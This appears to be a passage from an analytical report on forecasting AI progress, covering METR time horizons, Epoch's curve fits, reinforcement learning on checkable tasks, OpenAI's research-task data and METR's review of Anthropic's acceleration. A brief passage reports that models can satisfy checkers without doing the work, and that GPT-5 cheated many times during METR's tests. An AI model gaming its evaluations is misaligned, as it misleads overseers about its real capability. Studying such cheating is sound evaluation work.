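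The date at which the final slope begins matters to a forecaster because it determines which models are used to estimate that slope. Moving the start of METR's fit from 2023 to 2024 brings the forecast date for a one-working-month horizon forward by five months, and the date for a 125-year horizon forward by 20 months. Like Epoch AI's test on the ECI, this comparison cannot show whether the slope changed suddenly or gradually.

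### 50% or 80% success

The required success rate affects the length of the horizon more than its growth rate. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons but had nearly the same doubling time. If both double every 131 days, the 80% horizon reaches any given length 9 to 11 months after the 50% horizon.

The Bayesian reanalysis gives a wider range because "80% success" can mean either an 80% chance on a task of average difficulty for its length or an 80% average over all tasks of that length. Suppose half the two-hour tasks are easy, with a 98% success rate, and half are hard, with a 40% rate. The average rate is 69%, but a task halfway between them in difficulty would have a rate of about 85%. Around 50%, the two rates are about the same, because easy tasks raise the average about as much as hard tasks lower it.

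| Ability over time | One month at 50% | One month at 80%, average task | One month at 80%, all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 | February 2029 | October 2030 |
| Power law | January 2028 | April 2028 | June 2029 |
| Quadratic | November 2027 | February 2028 | January 2029 |

On the straight line, using the second meaning instead of the first delays the forecast by 20 months. That is more than the shape of the curve adds at this milestone, so the choice of success rate is not always minor. The delay does not grow with distance, and is still 20 months for the 125-year horizon, where the shape of the curve makes a much larger difference.

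The size of the delay is disputed. The reanalysis concludes that METR's 80% horizons are about ten times too long. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR originally estimated about 15 minutes, while the reanalysis estimates 21 minutes for an average task and less than one minute for all tasks.

METR researchers replied that their method already comes close to the second meaning, because it fits each curve to easy and hard tasks together. The post's author withdrew the claim that METR had used the first meaning, but doubted that its method matched the second. A statistician who works with METR had built a similar Bayesian model and found 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's for recent leading models.

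The statistician suspected that the difference came from tasks with no measured human times. METR has to guess how long those tasks take, and the reanalysis counts errors in the guesses as real differences in difficulty. Only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in METR's suite have measured human times. For someone deciding what to delegate to a model today, it matters greatly whether the true 80% horizon is twice METR's figure or a tenth of it. In a forecast, a tenfold error in the level equals 3.3 doublings, which shifts the predicted date by a little over 14 months at one doubling every 131 days.

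### METR's other modelling choices

Other choices in the analysis usually move the date less. In a March 2026 note, METR tested how these choices affect its estimates, focusing on Claude Opus 4.6 because it was closest to the limit of the task suite.

The mistake that METR had just corrected was in regularisation, a penalty that keeps fitted parameters from becoming too large. It made each model's success curve too shallow, so a strong model's curve fell to 50% at too long a task length. Suppose a model succeeds on 80% of three-hour tasks. Its 50% horizon is 8.7 hours if its steepness parameter β is 1.3, but 12 hours if β is 1. The correction lowered recent 50% horizons by up to 20%. If horizons double every 131 days, a 20% reduction delays a forecast by about six weeks.

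The table gives the note's results for other changes, with the delay at the same doubling time.

| Analysis | 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| METR's corrected method | 12 hours | |
| Count no task as longer than 8 hours | about 10–15% lower | up to 1 month |
| Same steepness for every model | about 8 hours 20 minutes | 2 months |
| Adjust for errors in task lengths | 7 hours 38 minutes | 3 months |
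| Use only private tasks | 7 hours 11 minutes | 3 months |
| Use only private tasks and adjust for errors | 5 hours 20 minutes | 5 months |

Some of these alternatives are as defensible as METR's own method. When METR left out one family of related tasks at a time and predicted the results on it, the version with the same steepness for every model predicted best. The drop on private tasks came almost entirely from a few public machine-learning tasks on which Claude Opus 4.6 did very well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those tasks, and METR took the result as a sign of how much a few tasks can matter.

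The adjustment for task lengths is the least certain. METR estimates that 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and that 80% of its researchers' guesses fall within a factor of four. METR has probably overestimated lengths most for the tasks it lists as longest, which inflates the horizons of the best models. To estimate the effect, METR added more random error to the lengths, recorded how the horizon changed, and extrapolated back to zero error. But adding about as much error as the data already contained sometimes left the horizon unchanged and sometimes raised it by 150%.

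Doubling times are more stable than horizons because many errors affect all models alike. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertain human times and for people's failed attempts, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. If the people METR timed were all unusually fast or slow, by as much as individuals typically differ, the horizons would be wrong by a factor of 2.3. A 10% change in the doubling time shifts the working-month forecast by about seven weeks, and a 2.3-fold error in the horizons shifts it by about five months. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave harder tasks to more skilled people, a bias that might change the slope.

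The choices in METR's note affect the newest models most, so forecasts based on very short periods are more vulnerable to them. A line through just two models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 60 minutes and Claude Opus 4.6 at 12 hours, gives a doubling time of 97 days and reaches the working month in February 2027. If Opus 4.6's horizon is 7 hours 11 minutes, the doubling time becomes 122 days and the date August 2027. At 5 hours 20 minutes, they become 143 days and January 2028. In that last case, the lower starting point alone would delay the date by less than four months, but the slope is also shallower, which brings the total delay to about 11 months. One doubtful measurement would change the slope much less in a fit to all the record-setting models since 2024.

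## Whether gains on tasks suited to reinforcement learning stand for AI progress in general

The faster gains in benchmark scores since 2024 come mostly from tasks that a program can grade. Developers train models on such tasks, so models may have improved faster on them than on other work. A forecaster who applies the faster pace to AI in general assumes that the gains carry over to work that no program can grade.

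### How training on checkable tasks works

Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks repeats a simple cycle:

1. The developer gives the model a problem whose result a program can check.
2. The model attempts the problem several times. It chooses its words partly at random, so the attempts differ.
3. A program marks each attempt, usually with 1 for success and 0 for failure.
4. A training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make the steps in successful attempts more likely and the steps in failed attempts less likely.

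In a common version of reinforcement learning, the adjustment to the model depends on how far an attempt's score is above or below the average for that problem. A success scores 1 and a failure scores 0. If the model succeeds in 4 of 16 attempts, the average is 0.25, so each success counts as +0.75 and each failure as −0.25. If all 16 attempts succeed or all 16 fail, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

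The model needs no worked solution from a person, but it has to succeed occasionally on its own. If each attempt has a 10% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 16 attempts is 81%, compared with only 15% if each attempt has a 1% chance. Developers therefore need many problems of suitable difficulty.

Reinforcement learning suits mathematics and programming because a program can compare a number with the right answer, or run a set of tests, in seconds and at almost no cost. Newsroom America notes that the method is harder to apply where success is poorly defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction. A developer might have to carry out 16 research projects to grade 16 such choices.

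Benchmark designers also look for tasks that a program can grade, because they want to test every new model cheaply and without disputes over scores. One of METR's time-horizon researchers pointed out in January 2026 that developers can train on anything a program can grade. To avoid overstating real-world performance at all, a benchmark would need tasks more realistic than those developers train on, which is hard to achieve.

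A benchmark can favour the skills developers train for even if none of its questions leak into the training data. *How to game the METR plot* notes that most of METR's tasks between one and four hours long came from cybersecurity contests and machine-learning engineering, and that OpenAI had openly targeted these skills in its Codex coding models. The post does not accuse developers of chasing METR's results, since they probably have other reasons to want these skills. But progress on these skills may be a poor guide to progress on those that developers have not targeted.

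A model can also satisfy a checker without doing the work properly. According to METR's *June August 2025 progress report* (2025), an AI review of GPT-5's reasoning during METR's tests detected many cases of cheating.

### Epoch's comparison of eight curves

In April 2026, Epoch AI tested four measures of capability for acceleration: the ECI, extended back to March 2022 with a result for GPT-3.5; the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon; a mathematics index that combined MATH, FrontierMath, OTIS Mock AIME and MathArena results; and a measure based on WeirdML V2, the second version of a set of unusual machine-learning tasks.

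Epoch AI built the last two measures with the same kind of formula as the ECI, but used single questions instead of whole benchmarks. For WeirdML V2, it first corrected the scores for guessing and for questions on which a perfect score was impossible. It then fitted eight curves to each measure. In the table, y is the measure and t is time in years.

| Curve | Formula | Assumption about progress |
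|---|---|---|
| Straight line | a + bt | Constant pace |
| Reasoning split | Two separate straight lines | Reasoning models have their own level and pace |
| Line with optional breakpoint | a + bt, with at most one change of slope | The pace changes once if BIC favours it |
| Log-augmented line | a + t(b + c ln t) | The pace rises slowly |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | The pace rises by the same amount each year |
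| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 | The pace rises at a rate that depends on p |
| Exponential | a + be^(ct) | The pace rises by the same factor each year |
| Hyperbola | a + b/(t₀ − t) | Capability becomes infinite at t₀ |

Epoch AI used expanding-window cross-validation to compare how well the curves predicted later models. It fitted each curve to the models released before a cutoff date, measured the curve's errors on those released afterwards, then added the next model to the data and repeated the test. The first cutoff was January 2024 for the time horizon, June 2024 for the ECI, September 2024 for mathematics and January 2025 for WeirdML V2.

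Epoch AI's main result was the typical error on models released in the six months after each cutoff, a period it chose in advance. Extra parameters don't automatically help a curve in this kind of test, because a curve that fits noise will usually predict later models badly.

Epoch AI found strong evidence that progress since 2023 on the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index had sped up rather than followed a single straight line. Across these three measures, fitting separate trends to reasoning models and other models predicted best. Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved roughly two to three times as fast. On WeirdML V2, however, a single straight line predicted best.

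Epoch AI repeated the analysis with four versions of the data. One contained only record-setting models, and another the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The other two used daily values, one adjusted so that more frequent releases would not look like faster progress. The main conclusions held in all four. Epoch AI also left out one model, or a tenth of the daily data, at a time to see which curves performed nearly as well as the best one. For each accelerating measure, several smoothly bending curves did, so the study does not determine a precise growth rate.

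Fitting separate lines to reasoning models and other models also doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because within a few months developers increased reinforcement learning, gave models more compute for answering questions, and released models that wrote out their reasoning. The split is also easier to make in hindsight, since a forecaster in early 2024 had no reasoning models to fit the second line to.

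Epoch AI warns that the three measures showing acceleration concentrate on programming and mathematics, where programs can check answers and developers have tried hard to improve. Progress may not have sped up as much on tasks that are harder to check. The ECI and the mathematics index also overlap, since both use FrontierMath and OTIS Mock AIME. The agreement between the three measures is therefore good evidence of faster progress on checkable tasks, but adds little about other work.

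### What WeirdML adds

WeirdML can be an awkward example in this dispute because its tasks are also scored automatically. A model writes code that trains a small classifier, and its score is the classifier's accuracy. If reasoning models did not speed up progress on WeirdML, then gains on one kind of automatically checked programming do not always carry over to another. That would fit Epoch AI's suggestion that developers have not trained their models for WeirdML's restricted conditions.

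But Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML V2 data from before reasoning models, which makes a change of slope hard to detect. If five record-setting models appeared at even intervals over a year, with a typical deviation of 3 points from the true line, their slope would be uncertain by about 7 points a year in either direction. With nine models over two years, the uncertainty would fall to about 3 points. On the ECI, reasoning models improved by 14 points a year and other models by 6, a difference that could easily go undetected with only a year of early data.

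*WeirdML Time Horizons* converts results on the benchmark into time horizons like METR's and finds that a single curve fits surprisingly well from June 2023 to February 2026. The data start 15 months before the first reasoning model, which slightly strengthens the case against an acceleration. However, a language model estimated how long the tasks would take people, and a second analysis of the same benchmark cannot show whether progress on other kinds of work follows the same pattern.

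### Performance outside the usual benchmarks

METR's researchers have applied the time-horizon method to other domains. One of them wrote in the January note that horizons in mathematics are fairly similar to those in software, but horizons for using a computer through its screen are 40 to 100 times shorter. The researcher estimated Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at only about two minutes.

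A gap of 40 to 100 times equals 5.3 to 6.6 doublings. If the time horizon in the lagging domain also doubles every four months, models will reach any given horizon there 21 to 27 months later than in software. If it doubles every seven months instead, the gap will grow about sixfold in two years. The size of today's gap is consistent with either rate.

These comparisons do not separate checkable work from other work either. Horizons are short in computer use, which the researcher attributes partly to poor perception, even though a program can check whether many computer tasks ended correctly. Even within software, human time is not always a good measure of difficulty. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid freelance jobs, OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's success rate, and the researcher could not explain why.

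Judging code by human standards provides more direct evidence. Becker (2025), in *Why Agent Hype can fall short of reality*, distinguishes code that passes automatic tests from code that a project's maintainers would accept. Tests can show that code produces the right results, but they don't fully show whether other developers can build on it or whether it meets the project's standards. A model can therefore get better at passing tests while people still have to do much of the work to make its code usable.

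Becker describes a randomised trial in which METR recruited 16 experienced developers to work on 246 issues from their own open-source projects. METR randomly decided whether the developers could use AI on each issue. They took 19% longer on the issues where AI was allowed, mostly using Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 3.7 Sonnet. Economists and machine-learning experts had expected AI to reduce the time by roughly 40%. Afterwards, the developers still believed that AI had made them about 20% faster.

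The time spent checking AI output may explain part of this result. Suppose a developer needs 60 minutes to do a task by hand and 15 minutes to instruct an AI model and check its work. If the model fails, the developer does the task by hand. With a 20% success rate, the average is 63 minutes, which is longer than working without the model. With a 50% success rate, the average falls to 45 minutes, and with 80% it falls to 27. Becker suggests that developers may need 95–99% reliability before they can accept code without much checking.

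The trial shows that models with impressive benchmark results could fail to help experts on familiar code. It is weak evidence about 2026 models, because the tools date from early 2025 and the developers knew their projects unusually well. METR's later studies suggest a modest speed-up.

Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that METR's tasks are too unrealistic to support forecasts about work in general. He cites differences from real work that METR itself had listed: the tasks can be scored automatically, involve no other agents, rarely require using a limited resource sparingly, and rarely punish mistakes. These differences are good reasons to expect AI to succeed less often on real work, but they do not show that its performance there improves more slowly.

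METR added more open-ended tasks in its November 2026 report. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, which METR's researchers scored. According to Newsroom America, METR's staff considered none of these evaluations useful. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

Models did improve at designing evaluations. A year earlier, METR had rated models "clearly below the bar," but newer ones such as Claude Opus 5.5 were "borderline above the bar." Faisal instead reports that no model cleared the bar on judgement-heavy work. Either way, such ratings rank models but do not measure how far apart they are, so they cannot show whether judgement improved as fast as coding. Matt Putz, a METR researcher, expects trends on hard-to-check tasks to remain difficult to establish.

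### OpenAI's record of real research tasks

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often AI agents succeed at tasks that the company's own researchers give them. From March to October, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person an estimated two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

Results varied widely by type of work. The table combines figures from OpenAI, TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, and a Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Some rows are broad categories and others are specific tasks.

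| Type of work | Estimated success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% |
| Writing code for systems that run finished models | 25% |

Some coding tasks rank near the bottom and some communication tasks near the top, the reverse of what we would expect if only ease of checking mattered. Differences in length may explain part of the pattern, since monitoring a training run could involve many short jobs, while writing code for a large system requires knowing the rest of that system. Still, dividing tasks into checkable and uncheckable is too crude to predict how well agents will do a particular job.

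OpenAI also cautions that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate. The rise overstates the models' improvement if researchers learned to avoid tasks that agents do badly, and understates it if they delegated harder tasks as the agents improved.

### Naam's critique

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, the writer Naam uses these records to argue that forecasts based on benchmarks greatly exaggerate what AI can do. He puts the 80% time horizon on real tasks at about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The 80% horizons he infers from ECI scores are 41 and 33 times longer, respectively. The original *AI 2027* scenario overestimated the length of real tasks AI could complete by a factor of more than 100.

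Part of this gap arises because METR times skilled people who are new to a project, while an expert in the particular field may be up to ten times as fast. A full tenfold difference would reduce the gap to 3.3 times at OpenAI and 4.1 times at Google. The longer horizons are also estimated from the ECI, not measured by running the same models on METR's tasks. At five ECI points per doubling, an error of 3 points changes such an estimate by a factor of about 1.5.

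Naam accepts that steady exponential growth would quickly make up for even a large gap, since a factor of 100 is fewer than seven doublings. His more important claim is therefore that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than benchmark trends predicted. Google published results for only one period, so its data cannot show a growth rate.

Yet the success rates OpenAI published rose quickly. METR's logistic formula gives a rough idea of how both claims can be true. If the tasks in the two ranges take about 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the midpoints on a logarithmic scale, a success rate for each range is enough to calculate a horizon at any level of reliability.

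| Horizon implied by the two success rates | March 2026 | October 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% success | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 2.6-fold |
| 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3-fold |

Success improved more, in log-odds, on longer tasks than on shorter ones, which flattened the curve of success against task length. The 50% horizon doubled about every five months, a little slower than the 3.6 months Faisal reports for METR's tasks, but the 80% horizon took about a year and a half to double. Both doubling times come from the same four success rates, so a forecaster can make progress on real work look fast or slow by choosing the threshold.

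The 80% value is much less certain because it requires extending the curve to tasks far shorter than two hours. It happens to match Naam's 16 minutes, but he adjusted his figure upwards for unclear or impossible tasks and faulty tools. Such tasks matter a great deal at 80%, because if one task in ten is impossible, an agent must complete 89% of the others to reach 80% overall. Naam says his adjustment barely affects his conclusions, but a horizon this sensitive to flawed tasks is a poor basis for estimating a long-term trend.

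In *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think*, Hanania cites Naam while arguing with a critic who writes as Mouthy Infidel. The critic had pointed out that METR's horizons, the ECI and RE-Bench all show rapid growth, and Hanania replies that such graphs can mislead. He is right that their agreement does not settle the matter, because all three depend heavily on tasks that programs can score. But AI performance on real work at OpenAI has also improved quickly at the 50% level, which does not support the view that progress is confined to benchmarks.

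### How much has to transfer

The case for assuming faster progress in general depends on skills carrying over from one kind of task to another. Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, such as programming and mathematics, may teach models to plan, notice errors and try another approach, which are useful skills in other work too. If models can apply them there, gains in programming and mathematics should bring gains elsewhere.

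In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd considers it possible that models are learning general skills of this kind. A commenter objects that knowing how to carry out a plan is different from knowing which plan is worth carrying out, so a junior programmer who becomes good at projects lasting several weeks does not automatically become a senior programmer who can plan and guide a very large project over several years.

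To see how much depends on the answer, suppose ability on all tasks would have risen by 6 points a year without reasoning training, and ability on checkable tasks now rises by 14. If a share τ of the extra 8 points transfers to other tasks, ability on those tasks rises by 6 + 8τ points a year. The last column shows an index that gives checkable tasks 80% of the weight.

| Transfer (τ) | Yearly gain on other tasks | Distance behind checkable tasks after three years | Yearly gain on the index |
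|---|---|---|---|
| None (0) | 6 | 24 points | 12.4 |
| Half (0.5) | 10 | 12 points | 13.2 |
| Full (1) | 14 | 0 points | 14 |

With no transfer, other tasks fall 24 points behind in three years, about five doublings of the time horizon. Yet the index rises only 1.6 points a year more slowly than it would with full transfer, and a single ECI score is uncertain by about 3 points either way. A rapid rise in such an index is therefore weak evidence of transfer, even over several years.

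The table is only an illustration, because the ECI is not a weighted average and the figure of 6 points a year also comes mostly from checkable tasks. No comparable record exists for work that requires judgement. WeirdML suggests that transfer is incomplete, while the improvement in designing evaluations suggests that some transfer occurs, unless better judgement came from a separate source.

Even full transfer would support only the steeper line for other tasks. A forecast in which the slope keeps rising needs a further reason.

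### Why narrow gains could still speed up AI research

The best reply to doubts about transfer is that models may be able to accelerate AI development without it. If most AI research consists of checkable work, faster progress on that work could help developers build models that are better at other tasks too. Todd thinks coding by AI agents is especially important for starting this feedback loop, so he watches indexes with many coding tasks of this kind more closely than general ones.

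The effect depends on how much of the work AI can speed up. If AI makes a share c of the work k times as fast, and the rest takes as long as before, the whole project becomes

1 / ((1 − c) + c/k)

times as fast.

| Share of the work that AI speeds up | That share twice as fast | Ten times as fast | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.3× | 1.8× | 2× |
| 80% | 1.7× | 3.6× | 5× |
| 95% | 1.9× | 6.9× | 20× |

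If half the work needs human judgement, instant coding would at most double the speed of research. This estimate covers only labour, and the need for compute would make the overall gain smaller.

OpenAI's records give some support to the idea that much of the work suits AI agents. Writing research and infrastructure code was by far their largest use in the summer of 2026, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents*. But coding may make up a smaller share of research than of agents' time, since people may do the remaining work precisely because agents are bad at it. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that agents still rarely did high-level planning, and that hard-to-automate tasks could hold research back as they take up more of researchers' time.

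In a survey of 101 OpenAI researchers, the median respondent would give up 40% of their team's staff for three months to keep the best coding agents. If output is proportional to staff, this implies that six people with agents produce as much as ten without them, a gain of about 1.7 times. Todd cites a similar estimate of 1.6 times for Anthropic's researchers in the spring, which he thought would speed up overall progress by only about 1.2 times. Survey answers may be too high, since the developers in METR's trial misjudged even whether AI sped them up or slowed them down.

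According to the Russian report on OpenAI's data, people still came up with most of the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. Some pre-training specialists had developed ideas with Codex, and one credited it with important suggestions. Another thought people were still better at recognising promising ideas but had no confidence that this advantage would last.

The low success rate for building training and testing environments (29%) is especially relevant because developers need such environments to extend reinforcement learning to new kinds of work. An agent that could build them well might help developers make programs that check tasks no program can check today. Until then, relying on people to build environments limits how quickly reinforcement learning spreads.

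The reply therefore shows that acceleration could matter greatly without broad transfer, but the size of the acceleration depends on the share of research that AI can do. METR estimates that the pace of Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled, but Rodriguez points out in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that this estimate covers only tasks that are easy to measure.

### Choosing a slope for each kind of task

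For a benchmark whose answers can be checked, forecasters have good reason to extend the steeper line for reasoning models, then convert the projected ability into a score. Epoch's line reaches an ECI of about 170 at the end of 2026 and, at 14 points a year, about 184 at the end of 2027. On a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 180 and a slope of 0.1, the best score would rise from 27% to 60% during 2027. If ECI rose at the older pace of 6 points a year during 2027, the best score would reach only 40%.

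This forecast assumes that the test allows the tools and repeated attempts that models have in training. For a benchmark like WeirdML V2, extrapolating from its own past results is a better choice. The steeper slope may also end soon, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of training compute, as *METR Time Horizons* predicts.

For work that a program can't grade, the best guide is again past results on the same task, if any exist. OpenAI's success rate on real tasks of four to eight hours rose by 1.28 in log-odds over seven months. Another six months at the same pace would raise it from 35% in October 2026 to 62% in April 2027. This estimate is rough because it uses only two dates and the mix of tasks may have changed, but it doesn't depend on real work improving as fast as a benchmark score.

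A few verbal ratings, like those for AI-designed evaluations, support a forecast of further improvement but not a particular date. Forecasters can use the older slope and the steeper one as two scenarios and widen the range to allow for the unknown starting level. Benchmark results alone are not a good reason to assume that acceleration will continue.

An index that mixes tasks suited to reinforcement learning with other tasks can still help predict its own future values, but its slope depends on the tasks it includes and the models it compares. OpenAI's internal index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with 14 on Epoch's index since late 2024, but TechRadar notes that the two combine different benchmarks.

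Todd noticed a larger difference for Claude Mythos, which seemed to represent six months of progress in two on Anthropic's index but was on trend in an estimate of its ECI. He guessed that Anthropic's index contained more coding tasks for agents. A commenter explained that both charts used Anthropic's data, but the ECI chart converted the scores to compare Mythos with models from OpenAI and Google too. Anthropic's progress had sped up relative to its own past, but its models had not moved far above the industry's trend.

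To predict how an AI model will do on a real project, forecasters should estimate the project's parts separately instead of relying on the index. Suppose a project has five checkable steps, each with a 95% chance of success, and one decision that the model gets right 30% of the time. The model completes the project 23% of the time. Raising the success rate on every checkable step to 99% increases that to only 29%, while raising the success rate on the decision to 60% increases it to 46%.

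## Whether the steeper trend is a single step or a continuing acceleration

Forecasters who accept that AI progress has sped up still have to decide whether the pace rose once or will keep rising. If it rose once, the best forecast is a steeper straight line. The slope will keep rising if each improvement in AI helps developers make the next one sooner. Most of the evidence comes from Anthropic, which tracks its own pace and in 2026 let METR examine its internal data.

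### Dividing one slope by another

In the system cards that accompany its new models, Anthropic looks for acceleration in its AECI scores. It fits one straight line to the record-setting models before a chosen date and another to those after it, then divides the slopes:

slope ratio = later slope ÷ earlier slope.

A ratio of 1 means the pace has not changed, and a ratio of 2 means it has doubled. The size of the AECI unit cancels out in the division, but the test still assumes that a point near the top of the scale represents as much progress as a point lower down.

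Claude Mythos Preview made the test important in spring 2026. Anthropic's eight record-setting models up to Claude Opus 4.6 had improved by about 13.6 points a year, and Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above that trend line. The line rises 2.3 points in two months, so Anthropic had gained about 8 points in the two months since Opus 4.6, which would have taken seven months at the old pace.

The forum post *Over eight months of progress in two* converts the jump into 2.86 doublings of the time horizon, from 12 hours to 87. At five points per doubling, a gain of 8 points would raise the horizon to only about 37 hours. METR could establish only that the horizon was at least 16 hours, which is consistent with both estimates.

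Anthropic's next model, Claude Opus 4.7, was back within 1 point of the old line. But it scored lower than Mythos Preview, so it set no record and did not count toward the slope ratio. One exceptional model can therefore raise the ratio, and ordinary models released after it don't lower it.

A high ratio can also come from a single jump in level, with no lasting change in pace. Suppose a developer sets a new record every two months and normally gains 14 points a year. Six months after the chosen date, it gains an extra 6 points, then returns to its normal pace. The table shows the ratio a straight-line fit would give at different times.

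| Time since the chosen date | Fitted slope, in points a year | Slope ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 25 | 1.8 |
| 12 months | 22 | 1.6 |
| 24 months | 17 | 1.2 |

Later readings rose, whereas they should have fallen if Mythos Preview had been only a jump of this kind. The newsletter writer Zvi reports an estimated ratio of at least 1.5 in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, from September 2026, and about 1.7 in the card for Claude Haiku 5.5. METR then obtained 1.9. The rise is evidence of a real change in slope, but it is weaker evidence than three independent measurements would be, because the readings share most of their models. Infobae explains that METR's ratio is higher than Haiku 5.5's because METR included new models that Anthropic had not released.

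### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's staff worked with Anthropic's data from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published their report on 5 November. They saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training compute and algorithmic efficiency, internal surveys, and forecasts for a future model. They also conducted about 15 interviews.

凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives the slopes behind METR's ratio. Anthropic's AECI rose by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 points a year afterwards. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio is 1.5 to 2.8. Chan and Huamani, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, quote METR as saying that Anthropic made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the two years before.

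METR's interval covers uncertainty in the fit but not in the scale. When METR varied its assumptions about the difficulty of the benchmark tasks, the ratio ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. A ratio of 1.1 would mean almost no acceleration. Difficulty matters because the newest models score well on almost everything except the hardest tasks, so their AECI depends heavily on how much harder those tasks are than the rest.

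The report's overall judgement is separate from the AECI ratio. Most of the METR staff on the project concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast in October 2026 as between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German reprint of the report, notes that team members still disagreed.

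The reprint also lists reasons the estimate of the acceleration could be too high or too low. METR may have overestimated the acceleration if Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 was unusually slow. For example, if the normal pace was 18 points a year instead of 15, 29 points a year would be 1.6 times the normal pace. The AECI's focus on checkable tasks could also have made the estimate too high. METR may have underestimated the acceleration if it gave too little weight to signs that some growth rates had risen again recently, or to cases in which the AECI had grown more slowly than the models' effects on real work.

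Readers cannot check much of this. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. According to Xataka's *Anthropic pidió frenar el desarrollo de la IA*, Anthropic removed estimates of acceleration within training, forecasts for future models, the analysis of several bottlenecks, and the breakdown of progress between compute, data and algorithms. METR says it is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, but 凤凰网 notes that the public version also omits the specific evidence for this.

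Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster. He also said METR had been completely independent and many of its conclusions matched his own. METR accepts no payment for such work, although AI companies give it access to their models. Anthropic could remove evidence from the public report but could not change METR's conclusions, so the report is good evidence of what METR's staff believe but much weaker evidence that they are right.

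### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

Whether the trend steepened once or will keep steepening depends on the cause. If Anthropic's progress sped up because it hired more people or made one large improvement to its methods, that gives no reason to expect another speed-up. If progress sped up because Anthropic's models help with research, better models could speed it up again.

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. It thinks other causes played a large role when the acceleration began in late 2025, and that AI's share grew during 2026. The pace that results from AI alone is roughly

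1 + AI's share × (total pace − 1),

where the old pace is 1. With a total of 1.9 and a share of 80%, this gives 1.7. The table shows how the figure varies across METR's range.

| Total pace | If AI accounts for 50% of the speed-up | If AI accounts for 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3× | 1.2× | 1.2× |
| 1.9× | 1.5× | 1.7× |
| 3× | 2× | 2.6× |

A 1.7-fold speedup in overall progress implies that AI makes Anthropic's researchers far more than 1.7 times as productive. If software and training compute each accounted for half of past progress, and compute grows no faster than before, software has to improve 2.4 times as fast to produce that speedup. In METR's simple model of AI research, output is proportional to labour raised to a power between about 0.1 and 0.35. Making software progress 2.4 times as fast would therefore require 12 times as much effective labour if the exponent is 0.35, and 80 times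 as much if it is 0.2.

In informal Slack polls, Anthropic staff who used the most capable internal model did report gains of this size, saying on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, this was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR considers the polls very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and a gain in one person's productivity is not the same as a gain in the company's.

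The volume of code gives a lower figure. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026) argues that, if each line is as useful as before, AI coding tools alone must have made researchers more than twice as productive. In one standard formula, where coding takes a fixed share s of a researcher's time, eight times as much code multiplies output by 8^s, which is 2 if s is one third and 2.8 if s is one half. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions, and AI models may well write longer code for the same job.

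In METR's simple model, a doubling or tripling of researchers' productivity would not explain a pace of 1.7. With an exponent of 0.35, tripling labour makes software progress about 1.5 times as fast and overall progress about 1.2 times as fast. So either research responds much more strongly to labour than it does in the model, or the Slack polls are more accurate than METR thinks, or AI caused less than 80% of the acceleration.

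The last possibility has some support. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain much of the acceleration. Their analysis does not determine how much AI contributed. METR's finding on training compute does not directly contradict theirs, since spending also pays for staff, data and experiments.

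The AECI itself may overstate the acceleration. In the earlier illustration, fivefold growth in compute and sixfold growth in software efficiency raised the index by 15 points a year. With the same growth in compute, a 29-point rise would require software efficiency to improve about 140-fold a year. Anthropic may have found methods that good, or reinforcement learning may now add points on checkable tasks with less compute than before, so that a point no longer represents as much effective compute.

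### What public models show

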